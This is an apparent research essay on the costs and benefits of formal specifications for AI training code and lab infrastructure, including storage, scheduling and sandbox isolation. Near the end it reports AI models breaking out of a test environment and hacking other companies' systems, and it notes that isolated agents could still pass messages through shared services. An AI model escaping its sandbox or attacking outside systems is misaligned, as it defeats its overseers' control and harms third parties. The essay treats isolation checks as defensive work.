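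Open libraries change every day, but merge counts are a poor measure of how much the code's intended behavior changes. Developers merged 718 pull requests into Transformers in the second quarter of 2025, about eight a day. Gao and colleagues removed those that clearly weren't bug fixes, leaving 157. They kept 70 of 535 recent commits to NVIDIA's Megatron. The rest included new features, documentation and tests.

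Their tool correctly identified 122 of the Transformers pull requests as fixes for real defects. Of these, 56 fixed logic errors, 23 fixed incompatibilities (for example, after an interface changed or a module moved), and only four fixed crashes. One Megatron fault skewed training for months before anyone detected it. In most of these cases, the intended behaviour had presumably stayed the same and the code had failed to provide it, which is the kind of mistake a specification can catch.

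### What has lasted

Some of the operations this code relies on have barely changed. The MPI standard for parallel computing defined all-reduce in 1994, and today's GPU libraries use essentially the same definition. The rule for multiplying two matrices is much older, although engineers write new kernels for each generation of chips. A specification of either operation could outlast many implementations, provided it allows for differences in rounding.

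Frameworks have also lasted, but they have changed more than the operations they provide. Megatron-LM dates from 2019, and the Apertus team still chose it as their starting point. PyTorch is older. In *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give ChatGPT as an example of a product that relies on it, and they find that mismatched dependencies are one of the most pressing problems for people who build language models. Ferdous and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 40% of interface changes in Python packages break existing uses. A framework's age is therefore a poor reason to assume that a particular function will keep its signature.

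Within a framework, the core operations on tensors (the arrays of numbers that models compute with) are a safer target for formal methods than configuration options. Libtt can run TorchTitan on Tenstorrent's chips only because the operations TorchTitan calls have a settled meaning.

### What coding agents do to the rate of change

AI now writes most of the code at several leading labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into production in May 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI writes about 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). None of these figures separates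 training code from apps and websites, and a high AI share doesn't by itself mean that code changes faster.

Anthropic's output figures are more relevant to speed. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure probably overstates churn too, because some of those lines are additions, and a new module doesn't invalidate the specification of an old one. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher's monthly output from AI tools, measured in tokens, rose more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, but the token count includes text and code that nobody merged.

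Agents also make it easy to replace working code. Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview with Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI, describes a product team whose million-line codebase contains no handwritten code. When a new model was less likely to wait for slow builds to finish, the team went through four build systems in a week. Throughout, the team required builds to finish in under a minute. A research team with similar tools could presumably replace its own scripts as easily, although this example did not involve training code.

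Individual lines written by agents don't seem to be shorter-lived than those written by humans. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues found that agents' lines changed at a 17% lower rate than human lines in the same repositories when each pull request counted equally, but found no significant difference when each line counted equally. Earlier agents wrote this code in 2025, so code from today's agents could differ. On this evidence, agents increase churn mainly by producing more code.

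Their effect on interfaces depends on the task. Ferdous and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests to open-source Python projects and measured how many patches, meaning changes to a single file, contained a potentially breaking change:

| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
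| Chores, such as routine maintenance | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All patches | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer at building and riskier at maintenance. They class performance work as building, but agents did worse than people on it. ByteDance's engineers did a lot of performance work during their runs. Agents broke an interface in 11.3% of their pull requests and people in 21.18% of theirs, but this comparison favors the agents because the human pull requests contained about 36 patches each and the agents' about five.

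Agents can make more breaking changes than engineers even if a smaller share of their patches break something. If a lab's agents made eight times as many patches as its engineers once did, the overall rates in the table imply nearly four times as many breaking changes. For refactoring alone, there would be about twelve times as many. These figures are rough because Anthropic counted lines rather than patches, and its agents may do better than those in the open-source sample.

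Review slows some of this down. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding agents raised productivity but also lengthened reviews and led to more changes needing revision. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck at the company too.

Agents can also rewrite code while the required result stays fixed. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small model and asks them to make it as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that this is not a real-world training speedup, but it is an example of checks that remain useful while the code changes very quickly.

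### How far open repositories can stand in for a lab's code

Open repositories provide good evidence about the libraries a lab uses but poor evidence about its experiments. Even for shared libraries, a lab may receive the changes in a few large upgrades. Gao and colleagues note that frequent upgrades are impractical in deep learning because an upgrade can break compatibility or require costly retraining. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single debugging flag.

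Measures based on merged code would make research code look more stable than it is, because an experimental method that a researcher tries for a week and deletes may never reach the main branch. For private training frameworks, ByteDance's counts are more informative than a public project's merge history, but they come from one company and don't show what each update changed.

A lab can instead measure how its own code has changed, as long as it counts abandoned branches and copied scripts. It should give most weight to the past few months, because a rate of change measured in 2024 would leave out most of the lab's AI-written code.

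## Calculating whether a specification repays its cost

After estimating how long a specification will stay valid, a team can compare the estimate with the specification's break-even life. The calculation uses four quantities, all in person-months so that the team can add and subtract them.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | The cost of writing the specification and the code that checks it |
| B | The losses it prevents per month, beyond those that existing tests would have prevented |
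| M | Monthly upkeep, including time spent on false alarms |
| λ | The chance each month that the specification becomes obsolete |

### The payback formula

Each month that the specification is in use is worth B − M. Suppose it lasts through its first month and then has the same chance, 1 − λ, of surviving each further month. The expected number of months in use is

```
1 + (1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + ... = 1/λ
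```

so a 5% monthly chance of becoming obsolete gives an expected life of 20 months. The expected net value is

```
(B − M)/λ − C
```

which is positive only if

```
1/λ > C/(B − M)
```

C/(B − M) is the break-even life. If upkeep costs as much as the specification saves, no life is long enough.

A rewrite that keeps the same interface and results affects neither M nor λ, while an interface change adds to M. A change in intended behaviour adds to M if a small edit to the specification is enough. Otherwise, it makes the specification obsolete, which λ measures.

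### An example with ShardStore's costs

AWS's experts spent 21 person-months on ShardStore's checks, which stopped 16 issues. Leaving upkeep aside, the checks saved as much work as they required if each issue would otherwise have taken about 1.3 person-months. Excluding the two issues that were mistakes in the reference models raises that figure to 1.5. Counting bugs that engineers caught on their own machines would lower it. Bornholt and colleagues don't estimate how much work any issue would have taken. Most of the 16 could have lost or corrupted data, so it seems likely that many would have taken more than 1.3 person-months.

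To get a break-even life, assume that a specification costing 21 person-months prevents losses of 2 person-months a month and takes 0.5 to maintain. It then has to stay valid for 21/1.5 = 14 months. Only the 21 comes from AWS, so it is worth changing each value in turn:

| Assumption changed | Break-even life |
|---|---|
| None (C = 21, B = 2, M = 0.5) | 14 months |
| B = 4 | 6 months |
| B = 1 | 42 months |
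| B = 0.5 | Never repays |
| M = 0.25 | 12 months |
| M = 1 | 21 months |
| C = 42 | 28 months |
| C = 10.5 | 7 months |
| C = 1 | 20 days |

Halving B triples the break-even life, because upkeep stays the same while the savings shrink. False alarms can have a similar effect. If each takes half a day to investigate, 20 a month would use up the whole 0.5 person-months. A small specification is much safer. With the same B and M, one that takes one person-month to write breaks even in under three weeks.

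Under the model's assumptions, only a little over a third of specifications with an expected life of 14 months would last that long. The rest would not repay their cost, but the long-lived ones would make up for the losses. To have an even chance of repaying its own cost, this specification needs an expected life of about 20 months.

The formula also assumes that the specification is ready immediately. If the experts need nine months to write it and stop as soon as a change makes it obsolete, the expected life needed to break even rises from 14 months to about 18. The ShardStore team shortened the wait by delivering its models one component at a time.

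### How often training code goes wrong

For training code, B depends on how many faults occur, how much harm each one does and how many only the specification would catch. Most interruptions to training are poor targets for a specification. In the three months of ByteDance jobs that Wan and colleagues studied, errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, made up 36% of recorded incidents, and overloaded CPUs or exhausted CPU memory made up another 21%. Failures with a clear error message typically took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. A specification can't do much about a full disk, and catching a crash earlier saves little if engineers can find its cause in ten minutes.

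But code causes some of these crashes. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to user code. The incident counts also have no category for runs that produce plausible but wrong numbers.

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. The three most common symptoms were crashes, failed builds and incorrect results. Only nine of the bugs came from Megatron-LM, so the study is much more informative about the other two frameworks. It also excludes unfixed bugs. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 1,000 fixed bugs in deep learning frameworks, in which 24.3% gave incorrect results without a crash.

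Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking training, found 61 problems across 13 combinations of a framework and a model in September and October 2026. Of these, 32 were silent, an average of about 2.5 per combination. Nearly half of the 61 were in parts specific to one model, such as an unusual form of attention, so a lab that keeps changing its architecture should expect new problems regularly.

There is less evidence about how many silent errors a company has per month. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging system that helped ByteDance diagnose 20 production bugs in eight months, or 2.5 a month across the company. The true number is probably higher, since engineers only start debugging once they suspect something.

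A specification of the code wouldn't prevent all of these errors. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traced 88 silent errors to their causes. User code and frameworks accounted for 32% each, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. Some of the user-code errors were poor choices, such as an unsuitable loss function, and code that makes such a choice can still meet its specification. Hardware can also corrupt a correct program. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports 40 incidents at ByteDance in which defective GPUs silently corrupted data.

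### What one fault costs

Diagnosing an escalated failure on one production platform took 34.7 hours on average, according to Wen and colleagues, who take the figure from *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025). *L4* studied 428 failure reports from a large cloud company between May 2023 and April 2024. About 42% of the failures took more than a day to diagnose. Users normally tried to solve a problem themselves before reporting it, so the easy cases are mostly missing. Hardware was the most common cause, framework faults were a small share, and over half of the reports concerned crashes. The figure is therefore weak evidence about silent errors in training code.

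It is still useful for judging scale. If one engineer worked for all 34.7 hours, the diagnosis would take about 0.22 person-months. A specification that took as much work as ShardStore's would have to prevent 97 such failures to save the labour spent on it, so saved labour alone will rarely justify a large specification.

Computing time can add much more. If a person-month costs $40,000 and a GPU-hour costs $2, one person-month costs as much as 20,000 GPU-hours. The jobs in the *L4* study used 941 accelerators on average. If all of them sat idle during the diagnosis, the loss would be about 33,000 accelerator-hours, or 1.6 person-months. That is an upper estimate, because a company can usually give the machines to another job.

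Silent errors waste computing time before anyone starts diagnosing them. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. A bug in DeepSpeed limited the size of certain gradients on only one GPU in each group, so copies of some layers that should have been identical slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report that the developers took ten days to notice the problem and nine more to merge the copies and limit the damage. The GPUs ran for about 92,000 GPU-hours in those ten days, equivalent to 4.6 person-months at the assumed rate, but the developers kept the model, so they didn't lose all of that work.

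Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes another case, in which the developers had to restart the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. The framework split each layer between two GPUs but gave both the same random seed, so the starting weights in the two halves were correlated. The loss fell as usual, but after about a trillion tokens, evaluations showed the model doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, but the restart and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as much as the main run.

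Most faults take much less work to fix. Almost half of the fixes that Yu and colleagues studied changed ten lines or fewer. About 6% of the bugs stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments, and the worst could take far more work. Five developers spent about three and a half months on one fault in Colossal-AI, which would be 17.5 person-months if they did nothing else. Computing time is similarly uneven. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 400 failed programs at Microsoft in which failures during model evaluation were 24% of the total but used 81% of the GPU time. An estimate of B based on the typical bug will therefore be too low.

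These figures allow a rough check on the assumed B of 2. In one of the ByteDance cases, experts worked on a silent error for five days and made no progress. If two engineers lost five days to each of the 2.5 bugs a month, the whole company would lose 1.25 person-months of labour a month. A single specification would catch only some of those bugs, so a B of 2 is optimistic unless the specification also prevents large losses of computing time.

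The labour part of B is also shrinking. OpGuard cut diagnosis at ByteDance from days to minutes. *Ekka* (2026), a tool for silent errors in software that serves language models, diagnoses them for about $30 each. But faster diagnosis doesn't recover the work a run did before anyone noticed a problem. As diagnosis gets cheaper, the case for specifications therefore depends more on how early they catch a fault.

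### Bugs that tests would have found anyway

Only bugs that easier checks would miss should count toward a specification's benefit. Ordinary tests had missed some of ShardStore's bugs, but Bornholt and colleagues don't say how many. If ordinary tests would have caught half of the 16 with little effort, finding each of the other eight would have to have saved 2.6 person-months for the work to break even.

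Ordinary tests seem to miss a large share of silent training errors. The tool presented in *torchtest2* (2026), which checks a PyTorch model before training, could not detect 15 of the 18 silent errors that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues had released for study, because they occurred in places like the training loop, the data loader or the communication between GPUs. Running the whole recipe for a short time also misses errors. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems that Plumbline found were in runs that passed such a test. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrainVerify* that small tests can miss bugs that occur only at full scale.

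If one assertion that takes two days would catch most of the faults, a team should write it first and then recalculate B for the remaining faults. The rest of the specification may not be worth writing, even if the first calculation favored writing all of it.

### Rare losses, design benefits and stopping early

B is an average, and a rare disaster can make up most of it. A 2% monthly chance of losing 100 person-months adds 2 person-months a month to B. At the assumed rate, a run on 9,600 GPUs uses the equivalent of 100 person-months in about nine days. But a team with this specification would have about a 75% chance of going 14 months without the disaster arising, and might conclude that the specification was useless. Its own records can't show whether that is true, so it has to use evidence from other companies' failures. The average may also understate the harm to a lab that couldn't repeat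 the run, for example because its cluster reservation had ended.

Some benefits arrive during the initial work, like the discovery of DynamoDB's design flaw, and don't depend on how long the specification stays valid. If D is the value of what the team learns at that stage, the condition becomes

```
1/λ > (C − D)/(B − M)
```

If D is larger than C, the specification was worth writing by the time it is finished, and the team can delete it. This is the best argument for specifying a design that will change soon. But D is hard to estimate in advance, and engineers who enjoyed the work may overestimate it.

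The formula also assumes that the team spends all of C before learning anything about B. Suppose B is equally likely to be 4 or 0, M is 0.5 and the expected life is 14 months. Committing all 21 person-months upfront has an expected net value of zero. If a pilot that takes 3 of the 21 can show the team which B it has, the team can stop there in the bad case. The expected value is then half of a 28 person-month gain minus half of a 3 person-month loss, or 12.5 person-months, ignoring upkeep during the pilot. A pilot doesn't help when the benefit comes from preventing rare disasters, because the team would probably see none in a few months whichever value B has.

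Maintenance effort may be the least certain quantity for training code. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues argue that asking developers to write and maintain invariants by hand is impractical because frameworks and training methods change so fast. They don't measure that maintenance effort, and their paper presents a tool that infers invariants automatically. ShardStore's specifications took little effort to maintain, which is evidence against their claim, but its experts chose components with stable interfaces.

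### An experiment and a flagship run that share code

The same specification of the same module can be a waste of time for one project and a bargain for another. Suppose a specification costs one person-month to write and 0.1 a month to maintain, and that each month there is a 5% chance of a silent error that only it would catch. The experiment in this example runs on 64 GPUs for two weeks. The flagship run lasts three months on 9,600 GPUs, the size of ByteDance's production runs, and the error goes unnoticed for ten days, as BLOOM's did. Counting only computing time:

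| | Experiment | Flagship run |
|---|---|---|
| Time before someone notices | 2 days | 10 days |
| Loss from one error | 0.15 person-months | 115 person-months |
| B | 0.008 | 5.8 |
| B − M | Negative | 5.7 |
| Break-even life | None | About 5 days |

The cases have the same module, specification and chance of an error, and differ only in the amount of computing at risk, by a factor of 750. If the chance of an error in the flagship case were 0.5% a month instead of 5%, the break-even life would be about two months, still shorter than the run.

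Real experiments can be as cheap to repeat as the one in the table. *Numbat* (2026), a paper on the machine learning library of the same name, describes a training run that silently stopped improving at about a fifth of its target score and wasted about a day and a half on one machine before someone noticed. A researcher who expects losses of that size is right not to spend a month on a specification.

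But a lab may have many such researchers using the same module. If 100 of these experiments were running at any time, a bug in the module would affect all of them, and B would rise to 0.77. The specification would break even in about six weeks. No single researcher would have a reason to write it, so someone responsible for the shared code has to decide whether to do so.

Experiments also influence decisions about larger runs. SmolLM3's developers had used the faulty code in tests of the 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and the results had looked reasonable. One such test would have used only about 2,500 GPU-hours. In those tests, two newer optimizers became unstable more often than they had on a smaller model, and the team chose an older one, AdamW. Hugging Face suspects that the bug may have caused some of the instability but hasn't confirmed it. If it did, an estimate of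 B for the tests should include whatever the final model lost by using AdamW, as well as the GPU-hours.

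## Specifying the services around the training job

Every experiment at a lab, even a brief one, relies on shared services that store data and checkpoints, assign jobs to machines, control who can read what, and isolate untrusted code. The rules for these services don't depend on the model being trained. For example, a permission check gives the same answer whether a job trains a language model or an image classifier, so its specification stays valid when the architecture changes.

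These services are also more likely than research scripts to have a long-term owner. An Anthropic job posting describes a Sandboxing team in the company's research organisation that builds isolated environments for running AI-generated code. Another posting, from Anthropic (2026), describes a Security Engineering team that defines how people and programs prove their identity to the training infrastructure.

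| Service | What stays fixed | What kind of specification fits | Likely owner | What would make the effort fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact and checkpoint storage | The bytes behind a published name | Reference model | Storage or data team | Names that people expect to change, such as "latest" |
| Access control | How permissions combine and pass from one party to another | Reference model and invariants | Security engineering | Specifying who has access this week |
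| Isolation | Which parties must never affect each other | Invariants on the configuration, with model checking or proof at the boundary | Sandboxing team, and the cloud provider for the hypervisor | New features that nobody adds to the specification |
| Job scheduling | The limit on each machine, and one live copy of each job | Invariants and a protocol model | Cluster team | Specifying priorities |
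| Collective communication | The result of each operation, and agreement on the order of calls | Reference calculation and trace checks | Chip maker for the library, framework team for the calls | Specifying one particular order, which the next execution plan will change |

### A registry of datasets and checkpoints

Artifact storage is probably the easiest of these to specify. As an invented example, take a registry in which researchers publish a dataset or checkpoint under a name such as `data/web`, and later jobs fetch it by that name. If the bytes behind a name could change, two experiments with identical settings might train on different text, and nobody would know why their results differed. The property that matters most is that a published name never resolves to different bytes. This reference model defines the service:

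```python
class NameTaken(Exception): pass
class NotFound(Exception): pass

class ModelRegistry:
    def __init__(self):
        self.content, self.withdrawn = {}, set()

    def publish(self, name, data):
        if name in self.withdrawn or self.content.setdefault(name, data) != data:
            raise NameTaken(name)

    def withdraw(self, name):
        self.resolve(name)            # fails if the name is not in use
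        self.withdrawn.add(name)

    def resolve(self, name):
        if name not in self.content or name in self.withdrawn:
            raise NotFound(name)
        return self.content[name]
```

The model has the property because only `setdefault` writes to `content`, and it never replaces an existing value. A client can publish the same bytes twice, so it can safely retry after losing its connection. Labs sometimes have to withdraw data, for legal reasons or to save space. A withdrawn name stays reserved forever so that nobody can publish a different dataset under it. A job that asks for a published name therefore gets either the original bytes or an error.

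The test uses Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing. Hypothesis picks the order and arguments of the operations marked `@rule` and runs the check marked `@invariant` after each operation.

```python
from hypothesis import strategies as st
from hypothesis.stateful import RuleBasedStateMachine, invariant, rule

NAMES = ["data/web", "data/code", "run7/step-5000"]
name = st.sampled_from(NAMES)
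data = st.sampled_from([b"", b"old", b"new", b"x" * 100_000])

def outcome(action, *args):
    try:
        return action(*args)
    except (NameTaken, NotFound) as error:
        return type(error)

class RegistryTest(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.model = ModelRegistry()
        self.real = RealRegistry(new_backend())

    def compare(self, method, *args):
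        assert (outcome(getattr(self.real, method), *args)
                == outcome(getattr(self.model, method), *args))

    @rule(name=name, data=data)
    def publish(self, name, data):
        self.compare("publish", name, data)

    @rule(name=name)
    def withdraw(self, name):
        self.compare("withdraw", name)

    @rule()
    def restart(self):
        self.real.restart()           # the model does not change

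    @invariant()
    def every_name_agrees(self):
        for name in NAMES:
            self.compare("resolve", name)

TestRegistry = RegistryTest.TestCase
```

With only three names and four possible contents, the test often tries to reuse a name, with the same bytes or with different ones.

Now suppose the lab replaces the storage backend. The old one kept a separate copy of the data for each name on a shared file system. The new one is a cloud object store that keeps each distinct file once, under a hash (a fingerprint calculated from its bytes), and a table links names to hashes. In the test, only `new_backend()` has to change. Within seconds it might print this failure:

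1. Publish `old` as `data/web`.
2. Publish `old` as `data/code`.
3. Withdraw `data/web`.

The new code deleted the file when someone withdrew the first name, although the second name still referred to it. The old backend couldn't have had this bug, so its unit tests probably wouldn't cover it.

The team could also add a rule that moves the real registry to the new backend halfway through a test, again without changing the model. On the day of the actual move, the team could hash every file in both places and compare the hashes. At 10 gigabytes a second, this check would take under two hours for a dataset as large as Apertus's, which is 63 terabytes.

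Like the hash-map test, this one can't catch a race between two clients. If `publish` checks that a name is free before writing, both clients can find `data/web` free, and the second write replaces the first. A job that read `data/web` between the two writes has trained on data that is no longer stored under that name. The fix is a single storage operation that writes only if the name is unused, and a tool that explores interleavings can check this fix.

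If the model and test take a week to write (0.25 person-months) and 0.02 person-months a month to maintain, they break even within a year by saving about 0.04 person-months a month, or roughly 800 GPU-hours at the rate assumed earlier. Preventing one ruined test of 2,500 GPU-hours every three months would be enough.

Convenience is the most likely threat to this specification. Researchers will want a name like `data/web-latest` that always points to the newest version, but if published names can change what they point to, the registry loses its main property. A separate table of aliases would solve this if each job looks up the alias once, at the start, and records the permanent name.

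The registry guarantees only that it will return a checkpoint's bytes. The training framework determines whether a run resumes correctly from them, and Plumbline found faults there.

### Access control, scheduling and communication

In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company DeepSeek gives an unusually full account of such services. It describes the platform where its models run code during training and evaluation. One cluster of about 160 machines starts around three million sandboxes a day.

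People and AI agents manage DSec through the same interface. With the right permissions, either can create a subproject and pass on permissions and part of a quota. Nobody can grant a permission they don't hold, and a subproject's permissions and quotas can't exceed its parent's. These rules could stay the same however often the code is rewritten, and they are short enough to write as a reference model, as Cedar's rules are.

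Whoever writes the model would have to decide when to check quotas and whether a project's limit applies to each subproject or to their total. Suppose a project with 100 CPUs gives 60 to a subproject, and an administrator then cuts the project to 50. A check made only when the project grants quota would leave the subproject above its parent's limit. If a project with 100 CPUs gives 60 to each of two subprojects, neither exceeds the limit, but their total does. Random sequences of grants and cuts would reach both cases within a few steps.

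A specification of who may read a particular dataset would go out of date much sooner, because access changes whenever someone joins or leaves a project. It is better to specify the code that determines access from the current rules.

Scheduling has a similar split between limits and policy. DSec's placement engine chooses a machine for each new sandbox by sampling a few suitable ones and taking the least loaded. Because its information is always slightly out of date and a single job can request 32,000 sandboxes, it may send two requests to a machine with room for only one. The machine checks its own capacity before accepting a request, so it takes the first and rejects the second. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), placement needs only eventual consistency "as long as each compute node enforces local safety constraints."

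The specification can then be one invariant per machine, and engineers can rewrite the placement engine without changing it. But somebody still has to choose the limit on containers per machine. DSec puts up to 3,200 on one machine because most of them are idle while a model generates its next action. If that number were too high for some workload, the machine would run out of memory even though every check passed. It is also hard to specify that every waiting job eventually runs, because that depends on priorities, which managers change.

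Long training jobs also need a rule that only one copy of a job runs at a time. If a scheduler loses contact with a machine and restarts its job elsewhere, the first copy may still be running, and both may try to save the same checkpoint. AWS's engineers model protocol problems of this kind in TLA+ or P. The registry gives some protection here too. If the two copies publish different bytes as `run7/step-5000`, it accepts one and rejects the other.

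The chip maker writes most of the collective communication code, so few labs would gain much by specifying all-reduce themselves. But the lab's framework decides when to call it, and every GPU in a group has to issue the same operations in the same order. Suppose one GPU sends the gradients for layer A and then layer B, while another sends B and then A. If the two layers are the same size, the library may add A's gradients to B's without reporting an error. To catch this, the framework can log a label for each call and compare the lists from different GPUs. The check should require only that the lists match, because a new execution plan may harmlessly change the order on every GPU at once.

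### Proof at isolation boundaries

Cloud providers have gone furthest beyond lightweight methods in verifying isolation, partly because an attacker will search for the rare input that random tests miss. With Kani, a model checker for Rust programs, an engineer writes a harness that looks like a unit test but leaves the inputs unspecified, and a solver searches for any values that make an assertion fail. In one example from *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), random testing with more than 16 million inputs found no fault in a piece of networking code, while Kani found one in 20 seconds.

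AWS uses Kani on Firecracker, its open-source program for running microVMs, which are small virtual machines that share one physical machine. DSec also uses Firecracker, for security-sensitive tasks. A Kani (2023) blog post reports that a scientist from the Kani team and a Firecracker engineer wrote 27 harnesses and found six bugs in seven months. Five of the bugs were in the rate limiter, which stops one microVM from taking more than its share of the disk or network. If both people worked full-time, each bug took 2.3 person-months to find on average, somewhat more than at ShardStore.

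The rate limiter hands out tokens at a fixed rate, and each token lets a microVM transfer one byte. At first the code discarded fractions of a token, so microVMs got slightly too little. Engineers rewrote it to carry the fractions forward and proved by hand that the new calculation was right. A few months later they stated the property as assertions, and Kani reported that it was false. Suppose a token takes 1.5 nanoseconds and 11 nanoseconds have passed. The microVM should get seven tokens, which take 10.5 nanoseconds, but the code rounded this down to 10, so half a nanosecond could be counted twice. The bug was minor, since the excess was at most about 0.01%. The requirement that no microVM exceed its rate did not change when the engineers rewrote the code.

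The harnesses are still in use. Delmas and colleagues report that Firecracker now has 34, which run on every code change and take 21 minutes. That is seven more than three years earlier, which could mean that the first ones needed little attention or that much of the newer code has no harnesses.

Newer code was vulnerable. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in an optional way of connecting virtual devices. Someone with full control of a microVM could change a device's settings after the device had started, which could crash Firecracker or possibly let them run code on the host machine. Anthropic reported the flaw. The bulletin doesn't mention Kani, so it is unclear whether any harness covered that code. A team that relies on such checks should ask which harness covers each new feature.

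Kani also needs help with some simple code. Delmas and colleagues ran it on a short loop that calculates the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and it hadn't finished after an hour. Once they supplied an invariant for the loop, Kani finished in about half a second, though it checked a weaker claim about the result. Kani can't check concurrent code.

AWS went much further with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines on its newest general-purpose servers. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the older Nitro Hypervisor mixed isolation with device drivers and business logic, which made a proof much harder. AWS therefore moved isolation into a small separate component. The hypervisor still decides which machines to create, where to put them and when to run them,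 but it must call the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data. AWS can change those decisions without redoing the proof.

The engine's specifications and proofs ran to around 260,000 lines in December 2025, according to Mulligan (2025) in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and had reached 330,000 by the engine's general release in 2026. They establish, among other things, that one virtual machine can't read or alter another's private data. According to a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the proofs so far cover the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management and part of the handling of memory faults. The management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller are still to come. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, acknowledges that the proof also assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS plans to maintain the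 proofs as it adds features, which will take continuing effort.

AWS's announcements give the length of the proof in lines but not the effort in person-years. Amazon Science compares the proof's scale to seL4, an operating-system kernel whose verification took ten person-years for about 9,000 lines of code. AWS can spread that much work across every customer who rents these servers, whereas a lab would be doing it for one cluster.

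A smaller effort, on the scale of Firecracker's harnesses, could be worthwhile for an isolation component that a lab writes itself. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked other companies' systems, the company paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI says that raising security standards in its research environments has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." If a pause left 9,600 GPUs idle for two weeks, the loss would be about 160 person-months at the assumed rate. If each month carried a 0.5% chance of an escape that only the specification would prevent, the specification would save an expected 0.8 person-months a month, and 14 person-months of work would break even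 in about a year and a half, before upkeep. The loss would be smaller if the lab found other work for the GPUs, but this estimate also leaves out the harm to the companies that the models attacked.

A complete proof of isolation can show that two virtual machines never read each other's memory, but two agents could still exchange messages through any service that both are allowed to use. Some sandboxes also have weaker guarantees than a virtual machine. DSec reuses containers for short tasks and makes a "best-effort" attempt to clean up after each task. A lab could test that cleanup with little effort by leaving random files and processes behind and checking whether the next task can find them.

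### What labs have disclosed

Frontier labs have published little about using formal methods on their own infrastructure. The clearest example is 3FS, DeepSeek's open-source file system, whose repository includes specifications written in P. One models how 3FS copies data between machines, and its properties include that every write finishes and that version numbers increase. As *Lamport Agent* (2025) explains, a write passes along a chain of machines. Any machine can answer a read unless it holds a version that the last machine in the chain hasn't committed yet, in which case it queries that machine first. DSec keeps its sandbox images on 3FS, so a mistake in these rules could affect a very large number of training tasks. The specifications suggest that DeepSeek's engineers thought the protocol was worth modelling, but they don't show whether anyone has kept the models up to date.

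The public evidence about Anthropic's use of formal methods consists of job postings. One for operating-system security lists experience with formal methods as an optional strength, and one for firmware security lists formal verification in the same way. One version of the *Security Labs Engineer* posting names formal methods among several specialisms that would suit the role, but Anthropic's official listing doesn't mention them. The company evidently considers these skills useful, but the postings are weak evidence that anyone there writes specifications.

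The official listing describes work that would make specification easier. Anthropic's security engineers run experiments of about six months, and one of them prototypes a system in which researchers can reach a model's raw weights only through a programming interface. If that worked, the access rules for the weights would cover a small set of operations instead of every program that can open a file.

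### Rented infrastructure

A sceptic could object that labs don't own most of these layers. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024) reports that OpenAI built its research infrastructure on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. If the cloud provider has already checked its storage and hypervisor, the lab only has to specify configuration and glue code.

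For the hypervisor, the objection is right. A lab that wants proven isolation between virtual machines should rent it.

Glue code is different because it often has to guarantee things that the rented service doesn't. An object store normally lets its users overwrite files, so the registry's main property can fail even when the store works correctly. The provider can't know that `data/web` must never change. Some labs also build these layers themselves, as DeepSeek did with DSec.

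Configuration can also undo a provider's work. The Firecracker flaw affected only users who had enabled the optional device connection, and AWS says none of its own services were affected. A lab that runs Firecracker itself has to decide whether to enable the connection, and has to apply the patch.

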